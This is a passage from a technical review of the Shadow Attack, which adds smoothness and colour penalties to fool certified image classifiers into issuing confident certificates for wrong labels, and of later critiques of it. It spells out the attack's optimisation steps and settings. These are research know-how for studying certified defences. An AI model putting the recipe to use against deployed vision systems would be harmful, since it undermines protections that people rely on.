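For an attacker who is happy with any mistake, L can simply be the error on the correct label. Fooling a smoothed classifier into issuing a certificate takes more. If the noisy copies of the attacked image scatter over several wrong labels, none of them may win half the votes, and the classifier abstains. The attack therefore picks one wrong label ȳ and tries to make the copies agree on it. With p(ȳ | z) for the probability that the base network assigns to ȳ on an image z, the loss is the average cross-entropy over n noisy copies:

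L(θ, x + δ ‖ ȳ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(ȳ | x + δ + ξᵢ), where ξᵢ ~ N(0, σ²I)

This number is small when the network is confident of ȳ on nearly every copy, so the attacker now maximises −L minus the same three penalties. One run goes like this:

1. Start from a slightly randomised copy of the image.
2. Make 400 noisy copies of the current x + δ.
3. Compute the gradient of the whole objective, penalties included, with respect to δ.
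4. Move δ by 0.1 times that gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, for 300 steps in all.

Unlike PGD, the procedure has no step that projects δ back into a ball. The attacker repeats the run for every wrong label and keeps the best result. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has nine wrong labels, this takes 9 × 300 × 400, or about 1.1 million, passes through the network, compared with about 100,000 to certify the same image. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels per image, and a full search required too much computation, so Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes, numbered 100, 200, and so on up to 1,000. Their ImageNet results may therefore understate what a full search would find.

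Against CROWN-IBP, which doesn't use noise, the attack replaces L with the term that the defence minimises in training. This term is lower when the bounds are narrow, as a certificate requires.

### Total variation

Total variation is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values. In each colour channel, with i for the row and j for the column,

TV(δ) = Σ |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|

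and the totals for the three channels are added together. Speckle has a high total variation, because almost every pixel differs from its neighbours, while a gentle gradient has a low one.

Total variation was already common in attacks on printed objects. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attackers adopted it from Mahendran and Vedaldi to smooth noisy perturbations, and many later attacks kept it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) used posters and stickers to hide stop signs from an object detector. It first penalised an Lp norm, but the resulting patterns were so pixelated that they failed at a distance. Replacing the norm with total variation gave smoother patterns that worked from further away.

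Defenders had also used total variation. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) describes a defence that drops some of an image's pixels and reconstructs a simple image, low in total variation, from the rest. This removes adversarial perturbations because they tend to be small and localised. The defence removes much less of a perturbation that is low in total variation.

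Several formulas are called total variation. The survey's version takes the square root of the summed squares of the vertical and horizontal differences at each pixel, while *Attack Anything* (2024) sums the squares without taking the root. Ghiasi and colleagues write their penalty as the square of the absolute-difference version, apparently meaning that each difference is squared before the sum. The choice affects which perturbations are penalised least. For example, a brightness change of 0.1 can happen in one jump between two pixels or in ten steps of 0.01. The absolute differences add up to 0.1 in both cases, so plain total variation penalises soft and hard edges equally. The squares add up to 0.01 for the jump but only 0.001 for the ten steps, so squaring pushes the attack towards soft gradients.

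### Average change and colour

Total variation depends only on differences, so adding the same number to every pixel leaves it unchanged. With TV as the only penalty, an attacker could brighten or darken a whole photograph at no cost. The term C closes this gap. Ghiasi and colleagues introduce it as a limit on the change in the mean of each colour channel, but the formula they used for smoothed classifiers averages absolute changes:

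C(δ) = Avg(|δR|)² + Avg(|δG|)² + Avg(|δB|)²

If half the image gets lighter and the other half equally darker, the mean of each channel stays the same, but this C is still positive. The average absolute change in a channel is its l1 norm, the sum of its absolute changes, divided by the number of pixels. Against CROWN-IBP, Ghiasi and colleagues set C to the l2 norm of δ. The Shadow Attack therefore still penalizes large norms, but a large enough gain in the loss can outweigh the penalty.

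Neither TV nor C does much to stop the attack from tinting the picture. Adding 0.1 to the red channel everywhere has a total variation of zero and costs less under C than adding 0.1 to all three channels. Dissim deals with this by comparing the channels. Its general form is

Dissim(δ) = ‖δR − δB‖ₚ + ‖δR − δG‖ₚ + ‖δB − δG‖ₚ

When the colour penalty is small, the three colour values of each pixel rise or fall together, which makes the pixel lighter or darker and roughly preserves its colour balance. In their experiments, Ghiasi and colleagues squared the colour differences and took the l2 norm of the squares. Doubling every difference therefore quadruples the penalty, so faint tints add little to it and strong ones add much more.

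A stricter version, the 1-channel attack, needs no Dissim penalty. It copies a single array δ into all three colour channels, so the perturbation is exactly grey and Dissim is zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, it optimises 1,024 numbers. The 3-channel attack optimises 3,072 and uses λs to control how much the channels may differ. On images for which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain, the 3-channel attack always found an adversarial example, and the 1-channel attack did so for 98.5%. The 3-channel attack can also use any grey perturbation, so with a perfect search it would never do worse than the 1-channel attack. The small difference in success rates shows that changing the shading without changing the tint is nearly always enough to fool these classifiers.

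### A ramp, noise and two flat shifts

Four simple perturbations of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image show how differently norms and penalties rank the same changes. Values run from 0 to 1.

- The grey ramp goes evenly from −0.1 at the left edge to +0.1 at the right, in all three channels.
- The noise changes each value by +8/255 or −8/255 at random.
- The grey shift adds 0.1 to every value.
- The red shift adds 0.1 to the red channel only.

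Total variation (TV) is the plain sum of absolute differences, and C and Dissim use the formulas from the attacks on smoothed classifiers. For the noise, the TV figure is the expected value and the Dissim figure is approximate.

| Perturbation | l-infinity | l2 | TV | C | Dissim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey ramp | 0.1 | 3.3 | 19 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.031 | 1.7 | 187 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
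| Grey shift | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Red shift | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The ramp climbs by 0.2 from left to right in each of the 32 rows of three channels and doesn't change from top to bottom, so its total variation (TV) is 0.2 × 32 × 3 = 19.2. The noise has 5,952 pairs of neighbouring values. Half of the pairs are expected to be equal and the other half to differ by 16/255, an average of 8/255 per pair, so the expected TV is about 187.

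The ramp is the larger change under both norms, by a factor of about three in l-infinity and two in l2, but the noise has nearly ten times the total variation. A norm-bounded attack may use the noise, which is exactly at the usual CIFAR-10 cap, but not the ramp, which is far above it.

With the weights that Ghiasi and colleagues chose (λtv = 0.3, λc = 1.0 and λs = 0.5) and each difference squared, the penalties total about 0.05 for the ramp and 3.6 for the noise. Raising the network's probability for the wrong label from 1% to 99% on every copy improves the loss by 4.6, so the noise penalty would cancel most of that gain and the ramp penalty almost none of it. The penalty is 0.03 for the grey shift and 0.24 for the red shift.

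No Lp norm could reproduce this ranking, because a norm doesn't depend on where in the image the changes are. Randomly scattering the ramp's pixels over the image leaves every Lp norm unchanged but raises the expected total variation from 19 to about 410.

### What "statistical" means here

The penalties are statistical only in the sense that they reduce δ to a few hand-picked summaries, much as a mean and a variance summarise a list of numbers. They aren't fitted to photographs and don't estimate how likely the attacked image would be as a natural image. Other researchers had trained generative networks to produce natural-looking adversarial examples, but Ghiasi and colleagues considered none of these networks good enough to represent ImageNet.

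All three penalties also depend only on δ, not on x. A faint gradient gets the same penalty across a clear sky, where it might show, as across foliage, where it would probably disappear. The experiments of Sen and colleagues partly support the penalties and partly cast doubt on them. Their participants tolerated an even loss of contrast, which fits a preference for smooth changes. But if the altered pixels around the cat's eyes touched one another, they had a lower total variation than the scattered ones, which were harder to see, so TV would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Dissim may have failed in the same way on the panda, since it is zero for the more visible change if the three colour values moved together. These changes were small dots rather than broad shading, so the comparison with the Shadow Attack is loose. Still, it suggests that keeping a change grey doesn't by itself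 make it hard to see. A better argument for Dissim is that light and shade often vary in ordinary photographs.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, had made this argument a few months earlier. They wanted perturbations with "specific statistical properties", and pointed out that an attacker could pass off a smooth change as a natural phenomenon such as a shadow. The change could then be larger, since it no longer had to be invisible. Their attack solves

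minimise ‖δ‖₂ + λΩ(δ), subject to the network changing its label

where the roughness Ω(δ) = ‖δ − δ∗h‖₂² compares the perturbation with a blurred copy of itself, δ∗h. A smooth pattern hardly changes when blurred, so its roughness is low.

SmoothFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the attacked image close to the boundary between two labels. A smoothed classifier would probably abstain there or certify only a small radius. The Shadow Attack continues to lower its loss after the label changes, until nearly all the noisy copies get the new label, which moves the image further from the boundary.

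Any smooth attack can push pixels in an already bright area above 1, and cutting each pixel back separately creates new edges in the perturbation. Dabouei and colleagues addressed this by spreading the correction over neighbouring pixels with the same kind of blur.

### Penalty and constraint

Penalties are older than norm-bounded attacks such as PGD. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish attacks that optimise the size of the perturbation from attacks that only keep it within a limit. The attack with which Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated adversarial examples for deep networks belongs to the optimising kind. It minimises

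c‖δ‖₂ + L(f(x + δ), y′)

where y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner has the same form and searches for the value of c that gives the smallest perturbation. Results from such attacks are easy to compare, because the size of δ is the result. The Shadow Attack keeps its weights fixed, and Ghiasi and colleagues report certified radii and error rates but not the norms of their perturbations.

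If a perturbation δ* is optimal for some fixed penalty weights, it also minimizes the loss when the penalties are replaced by caps set at C(δ*), TV(δ*) and Dissim(δ*). Any perturbation within these caps that had a better loss would also have a better total, so δ* would not have been optimal. However, the caps are known only after the attack has finished, and they differ from image to image.

The same penalty weights can allow a much larger change to one image than to another. In a simplified case, suppose the attacker only lightens the whole image by s, which improves the loss by a·s, where a depends on the image. With λc = 1, the penalty is 3s², because each of the three channels contributes s². The attacker maximizes a·s − 3s² by choosing s = a/6. An image with a = 0.6 is lightened by 0.1, while an image with a = 1.8 is lightened by 0.3, because its label is easier to influence through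 brightness.

A success rate at fixed λ is not comparable to a success rate at fixed ε. If PGD at 8/255 fools a network on half of the test images, the network's accuracy inside that ball is at most 50%. The Shadow Attack's 98.5% success rate does not give a similar bound, because it combines successes with perturbations of very different sizes. A cap on the norm also guarantees that every altered image stays within the limit, which a penalty cannot do.

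The original Shadow Attack does not cap the l2 norm of its perturbations. For a fair comparison with their own method, Vo, Haq and colleagues built a bounded version in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026) and ran both at the same l2 limits, from 2 to 10. They also show two ImageNet examples from the unbounded attack, with l2 norms of 13.28 and 12.94. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, the first perturbation would change each colour value by almost 9 of 255 steps. The same norm would change each value in a smaller CIFAR-10 image by about 61 steps, so an l2 norm is hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

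Ghiasi and colleagues used λtv = 0.3 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the penalty is a sum of squared differences, the same weight penalizes noise far more heavily on the larger images. For random noise of 8/255, the penalty before weighting rises from about 12 at 32 pixels square to about 590 at 224. For the grey ramp, it is about 0.12 at either size, because a wider image has more steps but each is smaller.

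### Settings and ablations

Ghiasi and colleagues used different settings for each part of their work:

| Setting | Smoothed classifiers | Ablations | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Noisy copies | 400 | 50 | none |
| λtv | 0.3 | 0.3, or varied | 0.000009 |
| λc | 1.0 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Channels | 1 and 3 | 1, or 3 when varying λs | 1 |

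For CROWN-IBP, λtv is more than 30,000 times smaller than for smoothed classifiers, and the learning rate is 2,000 times larger, presumably because the two losses and their gradients have very different scales. The weights therefore mean little on their own, and anyone who applies the attack to a new defence has to tune them again and judge from the resulting images when the penalties are strong enough.

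To find out what each part of the attack contributes, Ghiasi and colleagues ran an ablation study, changing one part at a time. They used ten images, the first from each CIFAR-10 class in the validation set. They tracked the loss, TV and C over the first ten steps and found that ten were enough for convergence, but ran the main experiments for 300 steps to be safe. If ten steps suffice in general, the attack needs only about one-thirtieth of the computation used in the main experiments, but ten images tested with weaker sampling are limited evidence for that.

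They then varied λs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and λtv from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.03, and printed the attacked images side by side. Setting λs to 0 removes the penalty on differences between colour channels, and setting λtv to 0 removes the penalty on speckle. In a perfect search, raising a weight can never increase its own penalty term, so the perturbations in each row become greyer or smoother as the weight rises. The main experiments used λtv = 0.3, the highest value tried, and λs = 0.5, the lowest nonzero value.

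The study doesn't vary λc, although this weight is 20 in the ablations and 1 in the main attack. Lightening a whole image by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.6 in the ablations and 0.03 in the main attack, so the attack that produced the ablation images had much less freedom to change brightness.

The sweeps also do not report how the certified radius responds to each weight. Ghiasi and colleagues present the ablations as showing why the parts of the attack matter for manipulating certified classifiers, but the pictures mostly show effects on appearance. The penalties are meant to keep the image acceptable to a viewer. In principle, removing one can only help the attacker reach a better loss, because the optimization no longer trades loss against that penalty. The ablations compare radii only once, on 100 random CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, where the 1-channel attack did almost as well as the 3-channel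 attack.

Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that their perturbations are often less perceptible than norm-bounded ones, but they report no test with human participants. Their only evidence that viewers accept the images is the printed examples, which include nine randomly selected CIFAR-10 images. These examples don't show how often people would notice a change or still give the original label. The attack success rates therefore measure only how the classifier responded and assume that the original label is still correct.

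The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a version of the attack in its *art.attacks.evasion* module. Its default values are those of the smoothing experiments: 300 steps, a learning rate of 0.1, 400 copies, weights of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.5, and noise with σ = 0.5. It works with ordinary and smoothed classifiers in TensorFlow and PyTorch. The user can name a target label or leave the attack untargeted, but there is no setting for ε. Because the attack needs a lot of memory, this version accepts only one image at a time, so attacking a test set takes a separate call for each image.

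### Smoothness without a smoothness penalty

The choice of norm also affects how smooth a perturbation is, even when the objective has no smoothness term. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine networks on four image data sets, capping the perturbation's Lp norm at ε, with p ranging from 1 to 2. To compare the values of p fairly, they chose the ε for each network, data set and p that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal level, then measured the resulting perturbations. Penalty attacks could be made comparable in the same way, by adjusting λ instead of ε.

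Duhme and colleagues measured smoothness in three ways. One compares a perturbation with a Gaussian-blurred copy of itself, and another compares it with a copy whose high frequencies have been removed. The third checks how well each pixel can be predicted from the values and slopes around it. They knew of no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations, although the roughness term in SmoothFool uses the same comparison with a blurred copy, and attackers had penalised total variation for years.

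Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity, meaning how concentrated the change is in a few pixels, generally fell as p grew, but it peaked near 1.3. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between the two. The best p was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small local filters, and mostly higher and more variable for transformers, which relate distant parts of the image directly.

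These results don't show that a well-chosen norm can replace a smoothness penalty. Duhme and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so "smoothest" means smoothest among the norms they tried, and even those perturbations may be rough compared with a ramp. Their measures, like total variation, also depend on the perturbation's size. Halving a perturbation halves its distance from its blurred copy, so part of the apparent gain in smoothness at higher p may come from smaller changes to individual pixels.

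## Certificates issued for wrong labels (2020)

Ghiasi and colleagues wanted to produce an altered image that looked like the original, got a wrong label from the classifier, and received a large certified radius for that label. This is harder than only fooling the classifier, which takes just one mislabelled image, even if every image around it keeps the right label. They knew of earlier attacks that met the first two conditions, but of none that had tried to manipulate the certificate. In one of their ImageNet examples, a smoothed classifier certified the unaltered photograph to a radius of 0.13 and the mislabelled copy to a radius of 0.24. They call a certificate "spoofed" when it is mathematically valid but belongs to an attacked image with the wrong label.

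The task is harder because a certificate covers a whole neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the base network labels 45% of its noisy copies "cat" and 30% "dog". The most frequent label is now wrong, but the certification procedure abstains because fewer than half of the copies received that label. With σ = 0.5, a 60% share for "cat" would give a radius of only 0.13, and the attacker needs a 98% share to reach a radius of about 1.

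### The minimum size of the change

The two certificates alone determine how far the attacker has to move the image. Let the classifier label x as A with certified radius R₁, and x + δ as B with certified radius R₂. Then, in whichever norm the certificates use,

‖δ‖ ≥ R₁ + R₂

To prove it, suppose that ‖δ‖ were smaller than R₁ + R₂, and consider the image

z = x + (R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)) · δ

which lies on the straight line between the two. Its distance from x is R₁‖δ‖ / (R₁ + R₂), which is less than R₁. Its distance from x + δ is R₂‖δ‖ / (R₁ + R₂), which is less than R₂. The certificate at x therefore guarantees that z has label A, while the certificate at x + δ guarantees that it has label B. A classifier gives each image one label, so the two balls cannot overlap and ‖δ‖ cannot be that small. (Every value of z lies between the corresponding values of x and x + δ, so z is itself a valid image.)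 With smoothing, each certificate may fail with probability 0.001, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 99.8%.

Changing the label takes a perturbation of at least R₁, and spoofing a certificate as well raises the minimum to R₁ + R₂. This minimum is enough for a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, where moving the image straight toward the boundary by R₁ reaches it, and moving a further R₂ takes the image the required distance beyond. A deep network usually requires a larger perturbation, because certified radii tend to understate the true distance to the boundary.

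The Shadow Attack's perturbations are far larger than this minimum. In one of the two ImageNet examples that Vo and colleagues show, the original image has a certified radius of 0.40 and the attacked image has one of 1.14, so the bound is 1.54. The perturbation's l2 norm is 13.28, almost nine times the bound. In the other example, the radii are 0.58 and 1.23 and the norm is 12.94, about seven times the bound. Part of the excess probably comes from the penalties, which favour smooth grey changes over the smallest change that produces another label. Vo and colleagues later found much smaller perturbations that also spoof certificates.

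Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that spoofing requires large perturbations, meaning larger than the certified ball. Such perturbations aren't necessarily large to the eye. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius in their experiments was 0.47 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attacked ones. The sum, 1.12, comes to about 5 of 255 steps per colour value if the change is spread evenly, which is less than the usual cap of 8. The bound is weaker on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed 3.81, so two certificates of the largest possible size require a perturbation with a norm of only 7.62. Spread evenly, this is also about 5 steps per value. The distance bound therefore does not rule out a spoofed certificate on a large image that looks almost unchanged.

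With interval bound propagation, the user fixes one ε for all images, so both radii equal ε and the perturbation must have an l-infinity norm of at least 2ε. For the two settings that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked, this minimum is 4/255 and 16/255.

The bound applies only if the classifier gave the unaltered image its correct label, with a certificate. If the classifier had already mislabelled the image, the attacker only needs to obtain a certificate for the existing mistake, and may not have to move the image far.

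### Radii from smoothed classifiers

The attack on a smoothed classifier lowers the average cross-entropy of one wrong label over 400 noisy copies of the image, and repeats this for each wrong label it tries. Ghiasi and colleagues compare it to an earlier method for universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many different images. The shadow attack looks for a single change that works on many noisy copies of the same image.

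A low average loss leads to a large radius because it limits how many copies can receive a label other than the attacker's. If the base network assigns a copy some other label, it gives the attacker's label a probability of at most one half, so that copy's loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Since no copy has a loss below zero, an average loss of L means that the share of copies with some other label is at most L / 0.69. A loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees the attacker's label about 90% of the votes, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.64 with σ = 0.5. Certification uses fresh noise and a cautious estimate of the share, so the issued radius will differ somewhat.

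The table gives the mean certified radius in each experiment, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the change in the mean from unaltered to attacked images:

| Data set | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | +57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | +17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | +38% |
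| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | +9% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) | +3% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) | −38% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) | −38% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had the larger average radius at every noise level, by 9% to 57%, and their radii varied less. At σ = 0.12 their radii hardly varied, which suggests that most had reached the ceiling set by the number of noisy copies. The formula for that ceiling gives 0.22 for a unanimous vote among about 200 copies. If this explanation is right, more copies would have produced larger spoofed radii.

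Two of the three ImageNet results contradict Ghiasi and colleagues' statement that, for the various networks and values of σ, attacked images have larger certified radii on average than natural images. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the average radius of the attacked images is almost 40% smaller. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because Vo and colleagues report that the Shadow Attack experiments used 50 ImageNet images, and with that number both differences are more than four times their standard error. At σ = 0.25, the average radius of the attacked images is larger by only 0.01, which is less than the standard error of either average, so this result doesn't support the statement either. The ImageNet results do support the weaker claim in the abstract on the conference website, that the attack produces a strong spoofed certificate. At σ = 1.0, the attacked images' average radius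 of 0.64 corresponds to a vote of about 74% for the wrong label.

The smaller radii may be due more to the search than to the classifier. Ghiasi and colleagues chose the ten target labels on ImageNet by their position in the list, not by their likeness to the photograph. In the example they print, the attack changes the label of a black swan to "hook". Targeting another water bird might have been easier and produced a larger radius, but the ten labels may not have included another bird.

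The choice among labels also gives the attacker more attempts. Ghiasi and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do, and on CIFAR-10 they kept the best of nine attempts per image. An attacker who needs a particular label, such as a thief trying to be recognized as a phone's owner, gets one attempt per image instead of nine. The 2020 results don't show how often that attempt would succeed.

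The reported success rates, 98.5% for the 1-channel attack and 100% for the 3-channel attack, do not fully establish how often the attack succeeded. Both rates exclude images on which the smoothed classifier abstained. Vo and colleagues, who say they follow the definition used for the Shadow Attack, count an attack as successful whenever the classifier does not certify the attacked image as its original label. By that rule, an attack succeeds even if it only makes the classifier abstain or assign a wrong label with a tiny radius. The success rates are then evidence that the attack can remove the correct certificate, but the evidence that it can replace it with a wrong one of large radius comes from the table of radii.

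Ghiasi and colleagues left out abstentions, but they don't say whether they also left out images that the classifier had mislabelled before the attack. Smoothed classifiers make many such errors, especially when σ is large. Any mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 tests would have been easy successes, because the attack tried every wrong label, including the one the classifier had already given the image. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by attacking only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

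Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked SmoothAdv, a smoothed classifier that Salman and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples in 2019. Because their computing power was limited, they used 40% of the images from the main experiment, at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The unaltered images had an average radius of 0.60, up from 0.47 without adversarial training, and many reached the maximum. The attacked images averaged 0.65, the same as without adversarial training. Adversarial training thus made genuine certificates almost as large as spoofed ones, without shrinking the spoofed ones. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the larger radii on unaltered images come from the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues had described in networks trained for robustness, an explanation that is consistent with the experiment but not tested by it.

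### Spoofing interval bounds

CROWN-IBP issues its certificates without noise, so the attack needs another loss. It uses the one with which Zhang and colleagues trained the defence, and puts a wrong label ȳ in place of the correct one. For every other label j, the method computes a lower bound mⱼ on the lead that ȳ has over j anywhere in the box of half-width ε around the image. The classifier issues a certificate for ȳ if all these bounds are positive. The loss is the cross-entropy computed from these worst cases:

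L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

If a single mⱼ is zero or negative, its term in the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least log 2. Any image that brings the loss below log 2, about 0.69, therefore gets a certificate for the wrong label. The attacker minimises the same loss as the defender, but by changing the image instead of the network.

An ordinary attack uses only the scores of the image itself. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3 at the attacked image, but the bounds allow the lead to shrink by 4 within the box. The ordinary attack has succeeded because the classifier outputs "cat", but the worst-case lead is −1, so there is no certificate. An attack using the spoofing loss would keep changing the image until the lead there exceeded the amount by which it might shrink.

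When Ghiasi and colleagues kept the penalties but used ordinary cross-entropy as the loss, their error measure rose by roughly 50% on average. A rise of that size in their main results would leave between almost none and a quarter of the images with a spoofed certificate. This is the most direct evidence in their work that spoofing a certificate is harder than fooling the classifier.

The error measures need some care, because the one for unaltered images and the one for attacked images count different things:

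- Robust error is the share of unaltered images that the network either mislabels or labels correctly without a certificate.
- Attack error is the share of attacked images that the network either labels correctly or mislabels without a certificate.

A low robust error is good for the defender, and a low attack error is good for the attacker. Subtracting the attack error from 100% gives the share of attacked images with a spoofed certificate. The CIFAR-10 results cover nine small and eight large networks for each ε. Each cell gives the lowest, middle and highest error in per cent:

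| ε | Networks | Robust error, unaltered images | Attack error, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 52.46 / 57.55 / 60.67 | 45.90 / 53.89 / 65.74 |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 52.52 / 53.90 / 56.05 | 46.21 / 49.77 / 51.79 |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 71.28 / 72.15 / 73.66 | 63.43 / 66.94 / 71.02 |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 70.79 / 71.17 / 72.29 | 64.04 / 67.32 / 71.16 |

At ε = 2/255, between 34% and 54% of the attacked images received a spoofed certificate, depending on the network. At ε = 8/255, the range was 29% to 37%.

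For the smaller ε, the text of the paper gives a much lower rate than the table. It says that the attacked images certify "roughly 15% of the time" and adds in brackets that the attack error is below 85%. The bracketed statement is true, since the highest attack error is about 66%, but 15% is less than half the lowest certification rate in the table. The sentence may be left over from an earlier round of experiments. The table is the better guide because it breaks the results down by network family and the surrounding text refers the reader to it.

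The table also has a smaller mistake. Ghiasi and colleagues took the robust errors from the first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues and labelled the middle figure a mean, but the original gives a median. The middle columns therefore compare the median network on unaltered images with the mean over networks on attacked ones. This changes little, because the errors of the eight or nine networks lie within a few points of each other.

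Ghiasi and colleagues make a more misleading comparison in the text, where they say that at ε = 8/255 their mislabelled images certify even more often than natural images. The table shows that about 33% of attacked images got a certificate with a wrong label, while about 28% of unaltered images got one with a correct label. But the 28% leaves out the unaltered images that got a certificate with a wrong label, because robust error counts them as failures along with the uncertified ones. The total share of unaltered images with a certificate is therefore higher by an unknown amount, and may well exceed 33%.

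That unknown amount could be large. According to Zhang and colleagues, the networks mislabelled about 39% to 51% of unaltered images at ε = 2/255, and about 58% to 63% at 8/255. Ghiasi and colleagues don't say that they removed these images. If they attacked the whole test set, every spoofed certificate at 8/255 could in principle belong to an image that the network mislabelled even before the attack. That extreme is unlikely, since the attack worked well on smoothed classifiers. Still, readers can't tell from the table how many correctly labelled images the attack turned into certified mistakes. They would need the results on correctly labelled images alone, or at least the share of unaltered images that already had a certified wrong label.

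### What a spoofed certificate refutes

The certificates in these results remain technically correct, because the guarantee holds around the attacked image just as it does around the original. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the attacker as hiding behind the certificates. The Shadow Attack also does not lower certified accuracy, because on the images counted in that measure, it succeeds only with perturbations larger than the certified radius.

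The attack shows that a large certified radius does not guarantee that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image. It does not refute the certificate itself, which covers only whether nearby images get the same label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also points out that a certificate does not reveal whether an attacker has already compromised the sample.

Even without an attacker, a certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, because a smoothed classifier also certifies its ordinary mistakes whenever the wrong label wins clearly more than half of the votes. With the Shadow Attack, an attacker could nearly always produce certified mistakes on CIFAR-10, and with larger radii than genuine images have.

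Certificates for wrong labels don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't mention correct labels, and certified accuracy excludes them. But papers have described the guarantees more loosely. Ghiasi and colleagues introduce certified networks as offering "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated", which no certificate provides. Cohen and colleagues write that their prediction procedure limits the probability of "an incorrect answer" to α. The formal statement next to it makes clear that "incorrect" means a label other than the one the smoothed classifier would give with unlimited samples. A reader in a hurry could still take α for a limit on mislabelled images.

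The reply also creates a problem for the defender. If a certificate doesn't indicate whether the label is right, it is hard to see what a user should do with one when an image arrives. Issuing a certificate for each new input makes sense only if someone acts on it. A developer can use certified accuracy on a test set to estimate how well the system will withstand small perturbations, without issuing any certificates after deployment.

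*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes such a use as standard. The defender computes the certificate for each input, which an attacker may have altered, then uses the prediction if the input passes and abstains if it does not. A prediction that passes can be used "safely". This is sound within the paper's threat model, where the attacker can move a clean image x by at most r, the radius that the certificate covers. "Safely" then means that the attack has not changed the prediction, which is correct if the classifier was right about x.

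The argument holds only if the attacker stays within r, and the system can't check this because it receives only the altered image, not x. The attacker in that threat model knows the network but not the random noise the system will draw. Hiding the noise doesn't protect against the Shadow Attack, which optimises the image for random noise in general.

Abstaining at small radii could increase the share of attacked images among those a system accepts, because attacked images can have larger radii than genuine ones. The 2020 results for the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 allow a rough calculation. If the radii followed normal distributions with the reported means and standard deviations, a system that accepted only labels with a radius of at least 0.5 would pass about 45% of unaltered images and about 86% of attacked ones. If 1% of inputs were attacked, almost 2% of accepted images would be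 attacked.

For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 1.0 and a threshold of 1.0, the filter would help, by the same calculation. About 53% of unaltered images and 13% of attacked ones would pass, so if one image in 100 were attacked, about one in 400 of those that passed would be. However, the filter would reject nearly half of all unaltered images. The benefit might also disappear against an attacker who tries more than ten labels, or who knows the threshold and keeps optimising until the image passes. These percentages are approximate because real radii don't exactly follow a normal distribution, but the difference between the two cases is too large to depend on that.

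Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that certificates "are not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy". The evidence supports this well for accuracy, but for robustness it depends on what the word means. The radius is still an exact statement about small l2 changes, and the wrong label on an attacked image is indeed stable within that radius. Their remark that the SmoothAdv certificate should not serve as a measure of robustness goes too far if it covers this kind of stability, but it is fair if robustness means that the classifier keeps the right label whenever a person would.

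A system that acts on certificates can also be attacked without spoofing. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and push the vote close to an even split between two labels. The correct label still wins, as certified, but so narrowly that the prediction procedure usually abstains. If abstentions go to a human reviewer, an attacker can flood the reviewer with such images, using smaller pixel changes than a spoofed certificate requires. An image with a spoofed certificate, by contrast, passes without review.

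Few practitioners use certified defences, so these dangers so far apply more to system designs in research papers than to products. Ghiasi and colleagues name no deployed system that uses a label's certified radius to decide whether to trust the label.

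## Perceptual bounds and natural shadows (2020 to 2022)

The Shadow Attack's penalties depend only on the change made to an image. In 2020, two research groups instead measured a change by its effect inside a neural network, which also depends on the original image. Other researchers certified classifiers against specific transformations such as rotation, or attacked them with real shadows.

### Limits on activations

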